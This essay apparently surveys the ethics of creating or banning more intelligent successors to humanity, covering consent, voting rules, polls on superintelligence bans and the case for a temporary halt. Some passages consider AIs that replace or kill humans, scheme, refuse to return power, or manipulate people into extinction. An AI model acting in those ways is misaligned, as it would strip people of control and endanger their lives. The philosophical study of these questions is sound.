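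Further-loss views also count what would be missing after humans were gone. Successors could carry on our science and moral life. The philosopher Günther Anders feared that extinction would be a second death for everyone already dead, because no one would know they had lived, but successors could keep the records and remember us.

Successors couldn't supply human life itself. Samuel Scheffler lists singing, dancing, friendship, family celebrations and jokes among the things that would end with us. Successors might have their own versions, perhaps better ones, but these wouldn't make up for the loss of ours, just as the spread of Latin didn't make up for the death of Etruscan. In a peaceful replacement by conscious and decent successors, this would be the main further loss. Cohen's argument explains why it would be a loss, even though someone who measures only the amount of value in the world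 would hardly notice it.

Torres calls the third position pro-extinctionism. Its defenders think that the world would be better without us, though most of them reject violence. Their reasons give little support to successionism. If Benatar is right that coming into existence is always a harm, it would harm conscious successors too. The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement wants people to stop having children for the sake of the rest of nature, so it would have little reason to welcome machines that covered the fields with data centres.

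Murilo Vilaça and Lavazza proposed artificial successors as a fallback, and Torres objected to the proposal as "digital eugenics". In his reply, *Between Human Extinction and the Extinction of Good Arguments*, Vilaça (2026) agrees that human extinction is an important topic but argues that Torres's reasoning needs correcting at several points, and he lists "bundle of fallacies" among his keywords. But the distinction between the process and the state of extinction doesn't depend on Torres's other arguments. It is already familiar to anyone who has feared a painful death but not being dead, or the reverse.

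### Partial and impartial defences

Some people defend human survival because they are human themselves, while others look for reasons that even a neutral judge would accept. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel takes the first approach in *How to prevent the coming inhuman future*. He holds that being human has moral worth beyond happiness, and says one feels it most at Pompeii, where plaster casts show people holding hands as they died. He proposes a "Shakespeare Test" of whether a future civilisation could still appreciate Shakespeare and would still have something of his plays in it.

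Hoel's test does more to preserve human concerns than to preserve humans, since a conscious machine that loved *King Lear* and quarrelled with its own children might pass even if no humans were left. He also argues that we can't judge inhuman futures at all, because our ethics wouldn't apply to them. If so, we can't call them worse than ours. We could say only that we have no reason to exchange a life we understand for one we can't assess.

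An impartial judge's choice between humans and their successors would depend on what the successors are like. Alexander points out that a machine whose goal is to make paperclips would study physics, because that helps it make them, but might have no use for music, which may be a by-product of how human brains happen to work. The lack of music would be a reason to prefer humans to that machine, but not to one that composes music.

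Some opponents of successionism appeal to the Lindy effect to persuade people who care only about the long-term flourishing of intelligence. This is the rule of thumb that the longer something has lasted, the longer we should expect it to last. They argue that our ancestors survived billions of years of evolution, while AI is new and might kill us and then stagnate. They compare this to replacing all ants with new ones that are as clever as pigeons but have no instinct to dig nests or feed their young. The new ants would soon die out, leaving no ants of either kind.

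The example is a good warning against assuming that intelligence guarantees survival. But the ants fail because they lack instincts that a pigeon's brain couldn't replace, whereas a successor might be able to work out what it needed. It is also unclear where we should start counting. Our species is about 300,000 years old, far younger than the horseshoe crab's lineage. If we count from the origin of life instead, every living species has the same record, and an AI built from human knowledge might claim to continue ours. At most, the argument shows that successors would be wise to keep us alive as a precaution. That favours coexistence over replacement but doesn't settle whether humans may prevent successors from being created.

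Impartial defences can persuade people who feel no special attachment to humanity, but they would fail if successors turned out to be conscious, creative and durable. A defence based on loyalty to humanity would still hold in that case, but it can't persuade anyone who doesn't share that loyalty. Alexander's appeal to rights avoids both problems, although it applies only when somebody would violate those rights.

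### If the interests of AI outweighed ours

Impartiality could also work against human interests. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2025), in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, review three recent books on the moral standing of animals and machines and argue that widely held principles might require us to give human interests a much lower priority.

One way other beings' interests could outweigh ours is by number. There are about 10¹⁹ insects. If each can feel a millionth as much pleasure and pain as a person, together they can feel as much as ten trillion people, more than a thousand times the number alive. Machines could be numerous too. In the review's example, humans live modestly as janitors on a planet covered with computers that have a 1% chance of hosting a hundred trillion blissful AIs. The expected number of blissful AIs is then a trillion, over a hundred times the number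 of humans.

The other way AI systems might rank above us is by having greater mental powers than ours, like Agar's post-persons. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong find it "suspiciously self-serving" to say that humans are just above the only threshold that counts. We should be wary of a threshold that suits us so well, but that doesn't make it wrong. Buchanan's threshold, the ability to answer for one's conduct, has a rationale apart from our convenience.

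The argument is conditional. If certain common views about moral standing are correct, recent science and engineering threaten the priority of humans. This is not a claim that humans must give way. A reader can accept the conclusion, or find it so absurd that one of the views must be false. Both responses have troubling implications. Refusing to give up anything for a trillion happy minds seems callous, but so does letting a neighbour die to save ten million ants.

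Appeals to caution don't settle the question either. The philosopher Jonathan Birch argues that treating a feeling being as if it felt nothing is usually worse than the opposite mistake. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong reply that this depends on what we would give up. If we sacrificed people for machines that turned out to feel nothing, we would have been reckless.

Jeff Sebo denies that humans matter more than other creatures. He still thinks we may give ourselves some priority for now, because we have bonds with one another, can help those near us more effectively, and need to look after ourselves in order to help anyone else. But he thinks that in the long run we might have a duty to devote most of our resources to nonhumans.

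These conflicts arise only if the machines exist. If a trillion conscious machines would be entitled to nearly everything we have, that is a reason to think hard before building them, much as Agar argued about needy post-persons. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong mention a possible duty to create superior beings and then step aside. But even if such beings' interests would carry great weight once they existed, it wouldn't follow that we have this duty.

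### Declining to create and doing harm

Partiality lets a father give his daughter more than he gives other children, but it doesn't reduce what he owes them. He may teach her to swim and leave other children to their parents, but he may not hold another child under the water so that she wins a race.

Loyalty to humanity can be a good reason to decline to create successors, since declining takes nothing from them. But if successors existed and were persons, loyalty would not entitle anyone to kill them, enslave them, or ignore their pain because they weren't human. We could defend ourselves if they attacked us, but that right doesn't come from favouring our species, since we also have it against human attackers.

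It is harder to judge whether humans may favour each other when giving help. If a blackout left enough power for either a hospital ward or the computers that kept some successors alive, a doctor might be allowed to save the humans first, as a mother may pull her own son from a river before a stranger's son. The doctor would have a much weaker case if there were ten patients and a million successors. It would also be wrong to switch off a successor who was a person just to make electricity cheaper.

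Loyalty is also a poor reason for coercing people who don't share it. Someone who loves humanity as it is may refuse to work on successors and try to persuade others to refuse, but a ban needs a reason that also applies to people who remain unpersuaded, such as the danger to everyone's lives.

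## Whose consent is needed

Both the people who would lose from a ban on successors and the people whom successors would displace could complain that nobody asked for their consent. To consent is to agree freely, with a fair idea of what one is agreeing to. Consent often decides whether an act is wrong. For example, a surgeon commits assault if she operates on a patient who has refused, even if the operation would have been acceptable with his consent. But most acts don't need anyone's consent. A man may paint his front door purple even if his neighbours hate it, because they have no right to a say in the colour. A group's consent matters only if creating or preventing successors without it would violate its members' rights.

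### People who would be displaced

We can ask living people for their consent, and what they can forbid by refusing depends on what they would lose. If successors would kill them, every one of them would have to agree. Suppose 99% of humanity voted for everyone to die painlessly to make room for happier beings. The vote would not permit anyone to kill the other 1%, because nobody can give away another person's life.

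Lesser losses don't always require consent. Word processors put many typists out of work without their consent, but the inventors didn't wrong them, because a typist has no right to stop others from finding a better way to do her job. Losing humanity's leading place falls somewhere between being killed and losing a job. No one person owns that place, so no one person can veto its loss, but a people has some right to control its own membership and may object together to losing any real say in how it lives. Humanity's lack of consent counts heavily against creating successors who would kill us, and less heavily against creating successors who would only outdo us. It doesn't count against preventing their creation, because prevention displaces nobody.

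Shiller avoids the problem by rejecting force, so humans would die out only by choosing not to have children. But voluntary extinction requires practically everyone to agree. If a few thousand people kept having children, there could still be humans in a thousand years. If everyone's consent were respected, humans would therefore probably coexist with their successors instead of being replaced by them.

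If Vaccari is right that nobody can describe posthumanity, it is hard to know what one would be agreeing to, but consent is still possible. In 1967 Louis Washkansky agreed to receive the first heart transplanted from one human to another, although no doctor could tell him how it would go, and he died 18 days later. He was entitled to accept that risk for himself, but not for the other patients on his ward.

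### People who want successors

Some living people want to build successors, or hope that successors will cure their illnesses, and they would not consent to a ban. But others do not need these people's consent to refuse to help. If every engineer in the world lost interest in successors, the people who wanted them would be disappointed, but they have no right to other people's labour.

A ban on creating more intelligent successors uses force against people who want them created, so it needs a justification, but those people don't have to accept it. The police may stop a drunk driver who sincerely believes that he drives well drunk, because the other people on the road haven't agreed to risk their lives on his opinion. If people who want successors refuse to consent to a ban, their refusal therefore counts against it unless successors would endanger others.

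### Future humans and the successors themselves

People who haven't been born can't give or refuse consent. If we needed their consent for anything that affects them, we could neither create more intelligent successors nor ban their creation, since either choice shapes the world future people will live in. The best we can do is keep their options open, as a guardian does for a child. A ban does this better than creation, since people in 2100 could reverse a ban much more easily.

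A permanent ban would still bind people who never chose it. Thomas Jefferson wrote to James Madison in 1789 that the earth belongs to the living. He calculated that laws should lapse after 19 years, because most of the adults alive when a law was made would be dead by then. A ban that lapsed unless each generation renewed it would meet his objection.

Successors can't consent to their own creation, because they don't exist beforehand. The philosopher Seana Shiffrin argued in 1999 that this counts against creating anyone, including children. She imagined a rich man who drops gold cubes from an aeroplane on islanders he has no way of consulting. One cube breaks an islander's arm, and Shiffrin thinks he has been wronged even though the gold benefits him far more than the injury harms him. Unlike a successor, though, the islander would have existed anyway, with a sound arm and a comfortable life.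 If her argument still holds, it counts against creating successors but not against preventing their creation, which imposes nothing on them.

Once a successor existed and was a person, it could refuse to let anyone copy it, alter it or put it to work. But if its designers had built it to agree to every request, its agreement would be very weak evidence of consent.

### Imposing a risk that can't be undone

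Anthony Aguirre is the executive director of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against building superintelligence. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he allows that people may one day choose to build independent systems that are more like wise benefactors than tools. But he regards the decision as irreversible and thinks "humanity as a whole" should make it deliberately, instead of leaving it to a race between companies and countries.

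This view suggests an argument from consent, on which nobody may expose others to a serious risk of grave and permanent loss unless they agree. Creating successors would expose everyone to such a risk, because they might replace us, and hardly anyone has agreed to it. A man who points a revolver with one bullet in it at his sleeping neighbour and pulls the trigger wrongs her even if the chamber is empty, and even if he has left her a million pounds. If the argument succeeds, creating successors would wrong everyone who hadn't accepted the risk, so prevention is more than permissible.

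One objection is that a rule requiring everyone's agreement would block almost every large change. Even one refusal per million people would mean 8,000 refusals worldwide. Poland had a similar rule in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, when a single deputy could end a session of parliament and cancel everything it had passed. The country became nearly ungovernable, partly because foreign powers needed to bribe only one deputy. But the argument requires consent only for serious risks of grave and permanent loss. Railways transformed the world and killed many people, but they never threatened to kill everyone. Nuclear weapons did pose that threat, and people who accept the argument can say that the governments that built them also wronged everyone else.

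A ban on creating more intelligent successors would also be imposed on people. If a woman died during the ban of a cancer that successors would have cured, her loss would be irreversible, so both creation and prevention can lead to irreversible loss. But creators would expose people to a new danger, whereas a ban would leave her with a danger she already faces. Most people think this difference matters. It would be wrong for a driver to speed through a crowded playground even if he had no other way to reach a drowning child in time, and he doesn't wrong the child by staying out. A strict utilitarian would compare the expected deaths and ignore whether the danger was new.

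The most serious objection is that people constantly impose risks on one another without asking. Anyone who drives to the shops might kill a pedestrian. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed in 2003 that everyone has a right not to be put at risk by others, but that this right may be overridden if the risk is part of a fair system that benefits the person exposed. Pedestrians, for example, benefit from ambulances and delivery vans, and most of them sometimes travel by car. A successionist could say that successors would likewise benefit everyone they endangered.

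That comparison depends on the size of the risk. The World Health Organization estimated that about 1.2 million people died on the roads in 2021. A 1% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, or about 67 years of road deaths at that rate. Unlike road deaths, killing everyone would also leave nobody for the system to benefit.

People accept some risks to the whole world if the risks are small enough. Before CERN, the European physics laboratory, switched on its Large Hadron Collider in 2008, a few people feared that it would make a black hole and destroy the earth. Physicists replied that cosmic rays had been causing more violent collisions for billions of years without harm. CERN went ahead without everyone's consent, and it was surely entitled to. If developers had equally good evidence that successors wouldn't replace us, they wouldn't need everyone's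 consent either. But the people who want to build successors can't be the only judges of that evidence.

### A treaty against altering the species

George Annas, Lori Andrews and Rosario Isasi made an early proposal to let everyone share in such a decision. In "Protecting the Endangered Human" (*American Journal of Law & Medicine*, 2002), they drafted a treaty that would require countries to make it a crime to start a pregnancy with a cloned embryo or with one whose genes had been deliberately changed in a way its descendants would inherit.

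They feared that these procedures would eventually produce a new species of posthumans, who might regard ordinary people as inferior and fit to enslave or kill. Ordinary people might also attack them first out of fear. They therefore compared species-altering experiments to weapons of mass destruction. They held that no scientist, company or single country could authorise such experiments, because the experiments concern the whole species. Authorisation would require a democratic decision by a body representing everyone on the planet.

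No such body exists. The United Nations General Assembly gives Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, the same vote as India, with more than 1.4 billion. Without such a body, permission is impossible to get for now, but that doesn't refute the principle. If only the owner of a house can agree to its sale, his neighbours aren't entitled to sell it just because he is missing. But the principle may be too broad. Decisions about interest rates in Washington affect people everywhere, and few of us think the whole world should vote on them. The principle is more plausible if it covers only decisions that put everyone's life or freedom at serious risk, and then it depends on the same question about risk as Aguirre's view.

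Kornienko (2025) gives reason to doubt the forecast for genetic changes, arguing in *Creating Superhumans, Disrupting Human Nature* that a separate superhuman species is very unlikely. Enhanced people would have to stop having children with everyone else, and only strict control over reproduction could bring that about. This seems right, since people fall in love across most other barriers. But the argument is less reassuring about successors, who needn't be a separate species. A few thousand families far more intelligent than everyone else could come to run the world even if they could still have children with other people.

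Annas also appealed to human rights. He thought they rest on our belonging to one species, so changing the species would weaken their foundation. Elizabeth Fenton replied in "Genetic Enhancement – A Threat to Human Rights?" (2008) that anyone who invokes human rights has to show that somebody's rights would be violated. She argued that Annas had not shown this and was treating human rights as a trump card that could end an ethical dispute.

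In *Germline Engineering and Human Rights* (2018), the legal scholar R. Alta Charo gives another reason to doubt that rights depend on a fixed human genome. The genome has always changed, and many people carry genes from Neanderthals. Charo quotes Peter Mills of Britain's Nuffield Council on Bioethics, who thinks rights should be based on a threshold that a posthuman or an artificial intelligence could also meet. If so, sharing rights with other beings would not weaken ours, just as men's right to vote didn't weaken when women gained it.

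Fenton's criticism refutes the claim that altering the genome is in itself a violation of human rights. It doesn't remove the fear that posthumans would enslave people, and enslavement would plainly violate human rights. Annas and his colleagues needed evidence that enslavement was likely enough to justify a worldwide ban, and the mere possibility of a new species isn't such evidence.

### The freedom to build and to have enhanced children

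John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may coerce people only to prevent harm to others. On this principle, someone who wants to study intelligence or write clever programs needs nobody's permission, and other people's dislike of thinking machines is no reason to stop them. Society may intervene if the work seriously endangers people who haven't agreed to the danger.

Even then, a restriction should go no further than the danger requires. Aguirre proposes legal caps on the computing power used to train and run AI systems. He would still let developers build powerful tools, so long as no system combined great independence, wide scope and superhuman intelligence. He also wants developers of the most dangerous systems to be liable for any harm, whether or not they were careless. Liability is milder than a ban and works well for defects such as faulty brakes, but the threat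 of a lawsuit can't protect people from a disaster that would leave no courts to hear the case.

Parents have a stronger claim to freedom than laboratories, because decisions about having children are central to people's lives. Charo reports that the Inter-American Court of Human Rights found in 2012 that Costa Rica had violated human rights by banning in vitro fertilisation. Children can't consent to genetic enhancement, but they can't consent to their schooling or diet either, which also shape them for life. The philosopher Joel Feinberg held that a child has a right to an open future. As Charo explains his view, parents' choices are acceptable if they widen the child's prospects and wrong if they narrow them. Greater intelligence would usually widen a child's prospects.

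So only harm to other people could limit the freedom to have enhanced children. Charo doubts that enhancement would cause such harm, because similar fears about earlier techniques proved mistaken. In the 1970s, people worried that prenatal testing would increase the stigma on children born with Down's syndrome, but these children became more accepted. When doctors began testing embryos in the 1990s, critics expected parents to select for trivial traits, but parents have used the tests almost entirely to avoid serious conditions.

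This is good evidence about how parents behave but weaker evidence about successors, since none of these techniques produced children who could outthink everyone else. Still, any danger would come from many such children growing up together with advantages that others lacked, not from one brilliant child. A government could offer the enhancement to every family or limit its degree, and it would have to show why such measures would fail before forbidding parents to use it.

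Charo has similar objections to the Oviedo Convention, a 1997 European treaty that bars any attempt to change the genes of someone's descendants, even to prevent a lethal disease. The treaty that Annas and his colleagues drafted would forbid this too. A couple who gave their daughter a healthy version of a gene that most people already have wouldn't be creating a successor, and nobody could reasonably demand a say in the decision because of what she might do to humanity.

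### Majority, supermajority and veto

To decide about successors together, people need a rule for counting votes. The political scientist Douglas Rae argued in 1969 for simple majority rule, on the grounds that it gives people the best chance of getting their way if they don't know which side they will be on. This assumes that they would mind losing equally on either side. But people who think successors might kill them would mind having successors created against their wishes much more than having them banned against their wishes.

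As a rough calculation, suppose a share *p* of the population wants successors and each of them would gain *G* from their creation, while everyone else would lose *L*. The total gain exceeds the total loss only if *pG* > (1 − *p*)*L*, or *p* > *L*/(*G* + *L*). If *G* and *L* are equal, a bare majority is enough. If each loser would lose four times as much as each winner would gain, more than 80% would have to be in favour, and if nine times as much, more than 90%.

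The same calculation can support the other side. If each dying patient would lose far more from a ban than each healthy person would gain in safety, a bare majority of healthy people would not justify it. The calculation also adds up gains and losses without regard to rights, yet no majority, however large, can authorise killing the people who voted no.

A supermajority requirement also protects whichever arrangement is already in place. At present, developers may try to build successors unless a law stops them, so requiring a two-thirds vote for a ban would protect the developers. If a ban were already in place, requiring the same vote to lift it would protect everyone else. An individual veto would protect the existing arrangement even more strongly. If any one person could veto either creation or a ban, both votes would fail, and the outcome would be whatever happens when no decision is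 made.

It makes sense to require more support for the choice that is harder to reverse, much as clubs often require a simple majority to raise the subscription and two-thirds to dissolve the club. A majority could then ban successors for a limited time, while lifting the ban would require a much larger majority and good evidence of safety. This rule favours prevention, but people could accept it even if they were unsure about successors.

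### The Statement on Superintelligence

A public statement of October 2025 proposed something close to this. The Future of Life Institute organised it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence that would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers would build it safely and keep it under control, and until the project had "strong public buy-in". The institute's announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition on Superintelligence* (Hardin, 2026), defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The statement's signatories include the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice and Donald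 Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon.

Stuart Russell, who also signed, says the statement is a proposal to require adequate safety measures, not a ban in the usual sense. That describes only the first of its two conditions. Under the second, the prohibition would remain until the public wanted a superintelligence, even if scientists agreed that it would be perfectly safe. This condition treats people's agreement as important apart from their safety. That is reasonable if successors would take over humanity's leading place, since a people may care about governing itself even when somebody else would govern it well. It is harder to defend as a ground for coercing researchers, because bans are usually justified by the need to prevent serious harm.

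The statement doesn't specify which countries' publics must agree, how large a share would count as strong, or whether a vote is needed. For example, Americans might support a superintelligence that most Indians opposed, and it would affect both.

### What surveys have found

Several surveys have asked Americans about banning such systems. The institute released one with the statement. The firm Bryson Gillette conducted that survey online and by text message, and its *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. A campaign for human control of AI published another poll with *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026).

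*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of the public and AI researchers about machines that can feel. It defines subjective experience as having perceptions and feelings, such as pleasure and pain, from one's own point of view. The Sentience Institute's *AIMS Survey 2024* is part of a series that has tracked American attitudes to AI, particularly sentient AI, since 2021. The table gives results from earlier waves of that series.

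| Survey | Sample and date | Proposal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bryson Gillette | 2,000 US adults, 29 September to 5 October 2025 | Developing AI that significantly exceeds the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks | 30% never; 34% only once it is confirmed to be safe and controllable; 16% through normal business or as fast as possible |
| *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* | 1,004 likely US voters, March 2026 | A conditional prohibition on superintelligence | 69% in favour |
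| AIMS, earlier waves | 3,500 US adults in all, one wave in 2021 and two in 2023 | Bans on smarter-than-human AI and on sentient AI | 63% and 69% in favour |
| Dreksler and colleagues, public | 825 US adults, May 2024 | Governments should ban AI with subjective experience | 31% agree, 41% disagree |
| Dreksler and colleagues, researchers | 582 AI researchers, May 2024 | The same | 15% agree, 66% disagree |

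Campaigners have sometimes made the results sound simpler than they are. In the Future of Life Institute's announcement, its president, Max Tegmark, says that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. His figure seems to count everyone except the 5% who, according to the institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), want it developed as quickly as possible. But that 95% includes people who would let companies develop it in the normal way and people with no clear view. About half of the 64% who oppose development under present conditions would accept a superhuman AI that was confirmed to be safe.

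Survey results differ on whether most people support a ban on sentient AI. Dreksler and colleagues note that, unlike an earlier study, they found no majority for a ban. Part of the reason may be that their respondents could answer "neither agree nor disagree" or "I don't know", and 28% did. But even if all of them had supported a ban, the total would have been 59%, well below the 69% in the AIMS series. Different wording and samples probably explain some of the remaining gap. It would be rash to conclude that the public has a settled view when opinion varies this much with the question.

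Dreksler and colleagues also found that 41% of the public agreed that developers should never build AI with subjective experience, ten percentage points more than the share who wanted governments to ban it. Some people apparently think building such a system would be wrong but should be legal. That distinction is sensible, and a survey only about bans wouldn't reveal it.

### What opinion can show

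A decision is legitimate if those who make it have the right to impose it on people who disagree. Surveys can provide some evidence of legitimacy. Only 16% of Americans favour developing superhuman AI under present conditions, so the companies building it can't claim that the public has authorised them. Broad support for a ban would also make it easier to enforce without harsh measures.

But these surveys have much less authority than a public deliberation followed by a vote. Respondents in the Bryson Gillette survey read a short description and gave their opinions, knowing that nothing would happen as a result. When Ireland reconsidered its ban on abortion, 99 citizens spent several weekends hearing evidence and debating before they made recommendations, and the country voted in a referendum in 2018. The surveys also covered only the United States, which has about 4% of the world's people,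 so they can't show that humanity has agreed to anything.

Public opinion is even less able to show whether prevention is permissible. A 1958 Gallup poll found that only 4% of Americans approved of marriage between black and white people. The laws against such marriages were wrong even then, however popular they were. Likewise, a 69% majority wouldn't make it right to prevent the creation of successors if doing so would wrong somebody. If it wrongs nobody, an engineer may refuse to build them even if everyone else wants her to.

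## Judging particular cases

Whether a government acts wrongly in banning successors depends on what it forbids, for how long, and what would have happened otherwise.

Anyone judging a ban will mostly weigh the value lost and the harm to living people. The other two ways in which prevention might be wrong hardly matter here, because we have no duty to the universe and successors who never exist are not wronged.

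### A temporary halt

Suppose creating successors now has a 70% chance of going well, which is worth 100 points, and a 30% chance of an irreversible disaster, which is worth −100. Creating them now is worth 40 points on average, and never creating them is worth 0. Waiting lowers the value of a good outcome from 100 points to 98.

Suppose also that researchers use the delay to develop a test that gives the right verdict 80% of the time, and that people create successors only if they pass. There is a 56% chance that the successors are good and pass (80% of 70%), and a 6% chance that they are dangerous and pass (20% of 30%). Waiting is then worth 56% of 98 minus 6% of 100, or about 48.9 points, compared with 38.6 if people learn nothing and create successors anyway.

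| Choice | Chance of a good outcome | Chance of disaster | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create now | 70% | 30% | 40 |
| Wait, and create only if the test is passed | 56% | 6% | 48.9 |
| Wait, learn nothing, and create | 70% | 30% | 38.6 |

With the test, waiting is better as long as the loss from delay is less than about 17.9 points. If the loss is only 2 points, the test must be right at least 71% of the time for waiting to be better. If disaster were worth −1,000, creating successors now would be worth −230, and creating them after they passed this test would still be slightly worse than never creating them.

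A laboratory also learns less per month from a long halt than from a short one. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a laboratory that pauses while its safety knowledge grows. In its starting example, the first month of delay removes about fifty times as much danger as it adds. But at the same rate of learning, a 12-month pause is worth only about seven and a half such months, and a 24-month pause about ten.

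A halt is easy to defend if people use it to learn and will act on the results. Even a strict utilitarian could support it, because it loses little of the future's value. The serious objection is that some people alive now need the benefits of more intelligent successors sooner than a halt would allow.

### People who may die waiting

About 170,000 people die every day, many of them from diseases that a superintelligence might cure. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, therefore compares building one to risky surgery for a fatal condition. He considers only people who already exist. If they have 40 years left on average, and a successful superintelligence would give them 1,400, then launching it increases their life expectancy whenever (1 − *x*) × 1,400 exceeds 40, where *x* is the chance that it kills everyone, so any risk below about 97% qualifies. If success would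 add only 20 years to the 40, the limit falls to 33%.

Bostrom then asks how long to wait if the risk falls by a fixed proportion each year. On his formula, a 30% risk that falls by a tenth each year justifies a wait of about four and a half years, after which the risk would be about 19%. If it fell by only 1% a year, people should launch at once, because the small gain in safety would not justify the deaths during the wait. If it halved every year, a wait of about three years would be enough.

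He also expects safety research to advance fastest once researchers can study the finished system. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to reach that point quickly and then pause for a few months or years before full deployment. So his paper supports some temporary halts, though he doesn't endorse any particular policy.

The model makes short waits look more harmful than they are. It gives everyone a 1-in-40 chance of dying each year, which would mean about 200 million deaths a year. The actual figure is about 62 million, because most people are not yet old.

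Averages also don't show how gains and losses are divided among people. Bostrom says that *x* can stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. A treatment that was certain to kill nine people in ten and give the tenth 1,400 years of life would raise average life expectancy from 40 years to 140, but giving it to everyone would be mass murder.

In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom objects that Bostrom doesn't mention consent. A heart patient who chooses surgery risks his own life, but whoever launches a superintelligence risks everyone's. Haggstrom thinks that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a total ban, but that developers should at least have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. He also points out that many people care about future generations, whom Bostrom's calculation leaves out.

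These objections are reasons not to launch early, but people would still die during a halt. For an 85-year-old woman, a ten-year halt may be no different from a permanent ban. Bostrom observes that the old, the sick and the poor have more to gain and less to lose from haste, and that giving extra weight to the worst off would shorten the best delay. Reasonable people will disagree about how much weight to give the woman's interests against those of a child who could safely wait.

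Decision-makers may also have personal reasons to hurry. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) found that a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish people who value their own survival should accept an even higher risk. An ageing laboratory head is therefore a poor judge of how long everyone should wait.

Governments can reduce the harm of waiting by paying for medical research that doesn't need successors. Aguirre thinks that AI tools under human control could transform medicine. Bostrom accepts that effective treatments for ageing would justify longer delays. He calculates that if age-related decline were about to fall by 90%, people would have a lower risk of dying during a 50-year wait than they now have during a ten-year wait.

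### A permanent ban where coexistence was likely

Suppose researchers had good evidence that successors would leave humans alive, free and well provided for. A permanent ban would prevent a great deal of happiness and might deprive sick people of cures, without protecting anyone's life. Engineers could still refuse to build successors, since nobody has a duty to create happy beings. But a government that jailed people for building them would need another justification.

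In the best case, humans might live comfortably but lose any real say in how the world is run. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, the pseudonymous utilitarian blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues that we should welcome this. Designers could make AIs more virtuous than evolution made us, and superintelligent AIs would make fewer mistakes and could decide quickly enough to deal with rapid technological change. Every past society has made terrible moral errors, and ours is probably making some too. For example, we might mistreat conscious machines on a vast scale. Bentham's Bulldog concludes that AIs that reflect carefully on moral questions should eventually make most high-stakes decisions.

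Bentham's Bulldog sets six conditions for a handover to AIs. We should have strong evidence that the AIs aren't scheming. They should be excellent at philosophy, willing to revise their values, stable in what they want, and intelligent enough for the decisions they would make. They should also have proved themselves on smaller tasks, such as running a company. An early handover should be legally reversible, and humans might keep control of the solar system while AIs decided what to do with the rest of the universe.

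Bentham's Bulldog argues against keeping humans in charge with AIs as advisers, on the grounds that Magnus Carlsen wouldn't play better chess if a beginner could veto his moves. But Carlsen and the beginner both want checkmate, whereas people disagree about what a society should aim at. Bentham's Bulldog also compares handing power to AIs to electing representatives. But courts and police can help voters remove representatives who refuse to leave, whereas a legal right to take power back from superintelligent AIs would be of little use unless the AIs chose to respect it.

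If the argument for a handover succeeds, it counts strongly against a permanent ban, because a ban would prevent any AI that met the six conditions from ever existing. Bentham's Bulldog guesses that a world run without moral guidance would have less than 1% of the value of the best one. The argument hardly counts against a halt, since present AIs lack stable preferences and so fail at least one of the conditions. Bentham's Bulldog is wary of short-term measures against a handover, but only because they might stop it from ever happening.

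A successful ban would also prevent the mistreatment of conscious machines that Bentham's Bulldog fears. The main remaining objection is that it would prevent the good lives those machines might have had, but this makes a ban wrong only if we have a duty to create such lives.

A permanent ban is therefore probably wrong in this case. People who think self-government is worth some coercion could reasonably disagree, but they would have a stronger argument for a ban that each generation had to renew.

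### A permanent ban where replacement was likely

If successors would probably kill us, the danger to living people is enough to let governments prevent their creation, just as governments may stop people from making nerve gas. They probably must, since most of the people at risk have not agreed to the risk. Prevention can be justified even when disaster is unlikely, just as nobody may fly an airliner over a city if it has a one-in-ten chance of crashing.

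Strict utilitarians could disagree if they were confident that the successors would be much happier than we are. Someone who used Bostrom's life-expectancy calculation to decide what to do could also disagree, for the sake of people alive today. But both would be risking other people's lives without their permission.

A ban is harder to defend if humans would be replaced because they freely chose to have no children. Nobody's rights would be violated, and loyalty to humanity doesn't justify coercing people who don't share it. However, an intelligence able to persuade eight billion people to let their species die out could probably persuade them of almost anything, so we would have little reason to trust that their choice was free. A government could therefore reasonably refuse to let anyone build such an intelligence.

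The ban probably should not be permanent either. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for a worldwide ban on advanced AI. Their proposed treaty has no end date, but Bostrom notes that they seem to want superintelligence eventually. If successors are dangerous because nobody yet knows how to build safe ones, the reason for the ban will disappear once somebody does.

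### A ban on enhanced children

A ban on enhanced children interferes with people's bodies and families, and it may wrong the children too. Suppose doctors could alter an embryo so that the child would be far more intelligent than anyone now alive. If the law forbids this, the parents may still have the child without the alteration, and she would lack abilities she could have enjoyed. The case is different if parents can only choose between embryos, since a ban would then change which child they had.

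Her complaint isn't decisive, because no government owes every child every possible advantage. But she exists to make it, unlike the successors in the other cases, who are never created.

Some people would support the ban to save our species. In *AI and the threat of "human extinction"*, Torres (2023) distinguishes the "terminal" extinction of *Homo sapiens* from "final" extinction, in which the species disappears without leaving successors. If genetically modified posthumans outlasted us, our extinction would be terminal but not final. If parents brought this about gradually over many generations, it wouldn't have to shorten or spoil anyone's life. People who love humanity as it is might mourn the change, but that wouldn't entitle them to control other people's pregnancies.

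Inequality is a more serious worry. Savulescu's *Rational Freedom and Six Mistakes of a Bioconservative* describes the familiar objection that the rich would buy the best enhancements and worsen existing injustice. But the rich also buy their children private tutors, and the usual remedy is to improve schools, not to ban tutoring. Public funding for enhancement would answer the worry in the same way.

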